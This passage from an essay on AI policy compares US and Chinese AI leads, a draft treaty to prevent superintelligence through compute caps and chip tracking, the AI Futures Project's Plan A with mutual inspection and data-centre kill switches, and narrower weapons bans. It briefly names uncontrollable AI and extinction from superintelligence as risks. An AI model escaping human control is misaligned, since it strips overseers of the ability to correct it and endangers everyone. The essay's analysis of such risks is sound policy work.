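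He answers the first by citing figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. His reply to the second is that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards helped create carmakers such as Tesla and BYD. He answers the third by arguing that careless development spreads dangerous abilities to a country's enemies. He expects the early harm to come from cyberattacks and propaganda, followed by biological weapons and then uncontrollable AI. If every country removes its rules for fear of the others, all of them end up less secure.

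The point about the spread of dangerous abilities is the most persuasive, since a foreign spy can steal an American model and a criminal can misuse it. The comparison with cars is much less convincing, because fitting a cleaner engine is not much like waiting three months to train a model. The figure for the shrinking gap is old by now, and it supports both sides. If leads vanish within months, speed adds little lasting security, but a short delay might also lose the lead.

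In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated the American lead at four to eight months. It thought China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. The table gives a rough calculation that assumes a six-month lead. In one column China continues at its old pace, and in the other it slows to half that pace without American work to copy.

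| American developers stop for | Lead left if China keeps its pace | Lead left if China slows by half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 weeks | 5.5 months | 5.8 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| 6 months | None | 3 months |
| 1 year | China is 6 months ahead | None |

These figures are for a complete stop in development. A delay to public release need not shorten the lead, because researchers can keep working, as OpenAI's presumably did during the 13 days before GPT-5.6 became generally available. Publishing a safety framework or admitting an auditor takes almost no time.

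Amodei's waiting period would set American developers back more because it would recur with each new generation of models. If a generation takes four months to develop and the law adds a three-month wait, American progress would fall to four-sevenths of its old speed. A six-month lead would then last 14 months if China kept its pace. The lead would probably last longer, since developers could still do research with their older models while they waited.

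China would also need chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years. Each of the largest American cloud companies owned more, and the Chinese share had been falling. Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, but China still looks unlikely to pull far ahead suddenly.

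A lead is also worth little if the rival can steal the technology behind it. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against a state's hackers, and that slowing down while improving security might lengthen the lead. It adds that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. The objection is therefore strong against a long American halt with no agreement, but weak against disclosure, audits and short delays.

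### A draft treaty against superintelligence

A long halt would need other countries to join. Scher and colleagues, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think superintelligence built with anything like today's methods could well cause human extinction. Under their November 2025 draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence from being built, possibly for decades.

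The treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Coalition officials would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1's training run, at roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, would have exceeded the treaty's limit, though people could keep using existing models.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would track down existing AI chips through sales records, power use, spies and whistleblowers, and follow new chips from the factory. At first, inspectors would need regular physical access to check what the chips were doing. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025), or equivalent chips, outside a monitored site.

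At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, then after four years the same chips could train an equally able model in about three weeks. The limit would therefore weaken over time, so Scher and colleagues would also ban some AI research. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews and intelligence work.

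A country that cheated, or refused to join and raced ahead, would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, members could disrupt its work by other means, which Scher and colleagues compare to past interventions against weapons programmes. Some of those interventions were violent, such as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would have serious drawbacks. People would go without the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. Companies and investors would lose money. Governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers, and Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea". A country that withdrew could quickly resume the race because the chips would still exist. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction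 intolerable, but they acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not exist.

Koonin's third constraint is a serious problem for this design. With each year of the halt, people would believe they were missing more treatments and products, but they would not see the danger as long as the treaty worked.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project proposes a deal that would end sooner. Its *AI 2040* describes a future in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, and presents it as a recommendation called Plan A, not a forecast. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them all into data centres that the other side could inspect.

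Each government would regulate its own companies under a shared ceiling on capability that would rise over time. Companies would have to publish their AI research. In the mid-2030s both countries would pause AI development at about the level of the best human experts and use the systems they had by then to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Alexander thinks China might agree because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie.

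The planners expect to trace 98.5% of existing chips and calculate that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to become decisive. That estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If a dangerous system needed as much computation as all of today's AI chips could do in a year, the hidden chips would take 67 years with today's algorithms, but only about four if algorithms improved threefold every year. Plan A includes measures to slow that improvement, but the requirement to publish research would also give a secret project whatever the open ones had learned.

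If the deal collapsed, both sides would resume the race with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power as before. Plan A would therefore let each side destroy the other's newer data centres. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes kill switches that the rival controls and data centres in third countries (American ones in Mongolia, Chinese ones in Canada), so that destroying them need not kill anyone or start a war. Congress seems unlikely to agree to either.

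Rodriguez and Cox report that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. The other drawbacks are much larger. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036 or 2037. The planners give anything like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo thinks it would still leave about a 15% risk of total catastrophe. He compares taking that risk to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but considers the alternatives worse.

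Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that monitoring can reveal that a state has broken a deal but can't give it a reason to comply. Each side would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring hardware and the other side's first count of its own chips. He notes that, according to the project's own assessment of verification, many essential systems do not yet exist. The history of arms control supports his doubts that a deal would last. Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026.

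*AI 2040*, a critique that shares the plan's main title, objects that the plan details how to see and destroy computing power but gives no procedure for making decisions. This is a large gap, because the two governments would have to agree each time on whether the ceiling could safely rise.

### Narrower agreements

Koonin expects any comprehensive treaty to fail, but he would still negotiate over a few uses of AI: weapons that kill without meaningful human control, the design of biological or chemical weapons, and attacks on nuclear command systems. His model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which he considers better than nothing even though some members have broken it. Few people would miss these uses, so limits on them could last.

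Bans on specific dangerous uses of AI would not always be easier to verify than limits on frontier training. A specialised model for designing pathogens might need only a few chips, so inspectors would be less likely to find it than a frontier training run. In Koonin's best example, governments would avoid this problem by requiring companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, whoever or whatever had designed them. No comparable check exists for attacks on nuclear command systems, so a ban on those would depend mainly on each government's fear of starting a nuclear war.
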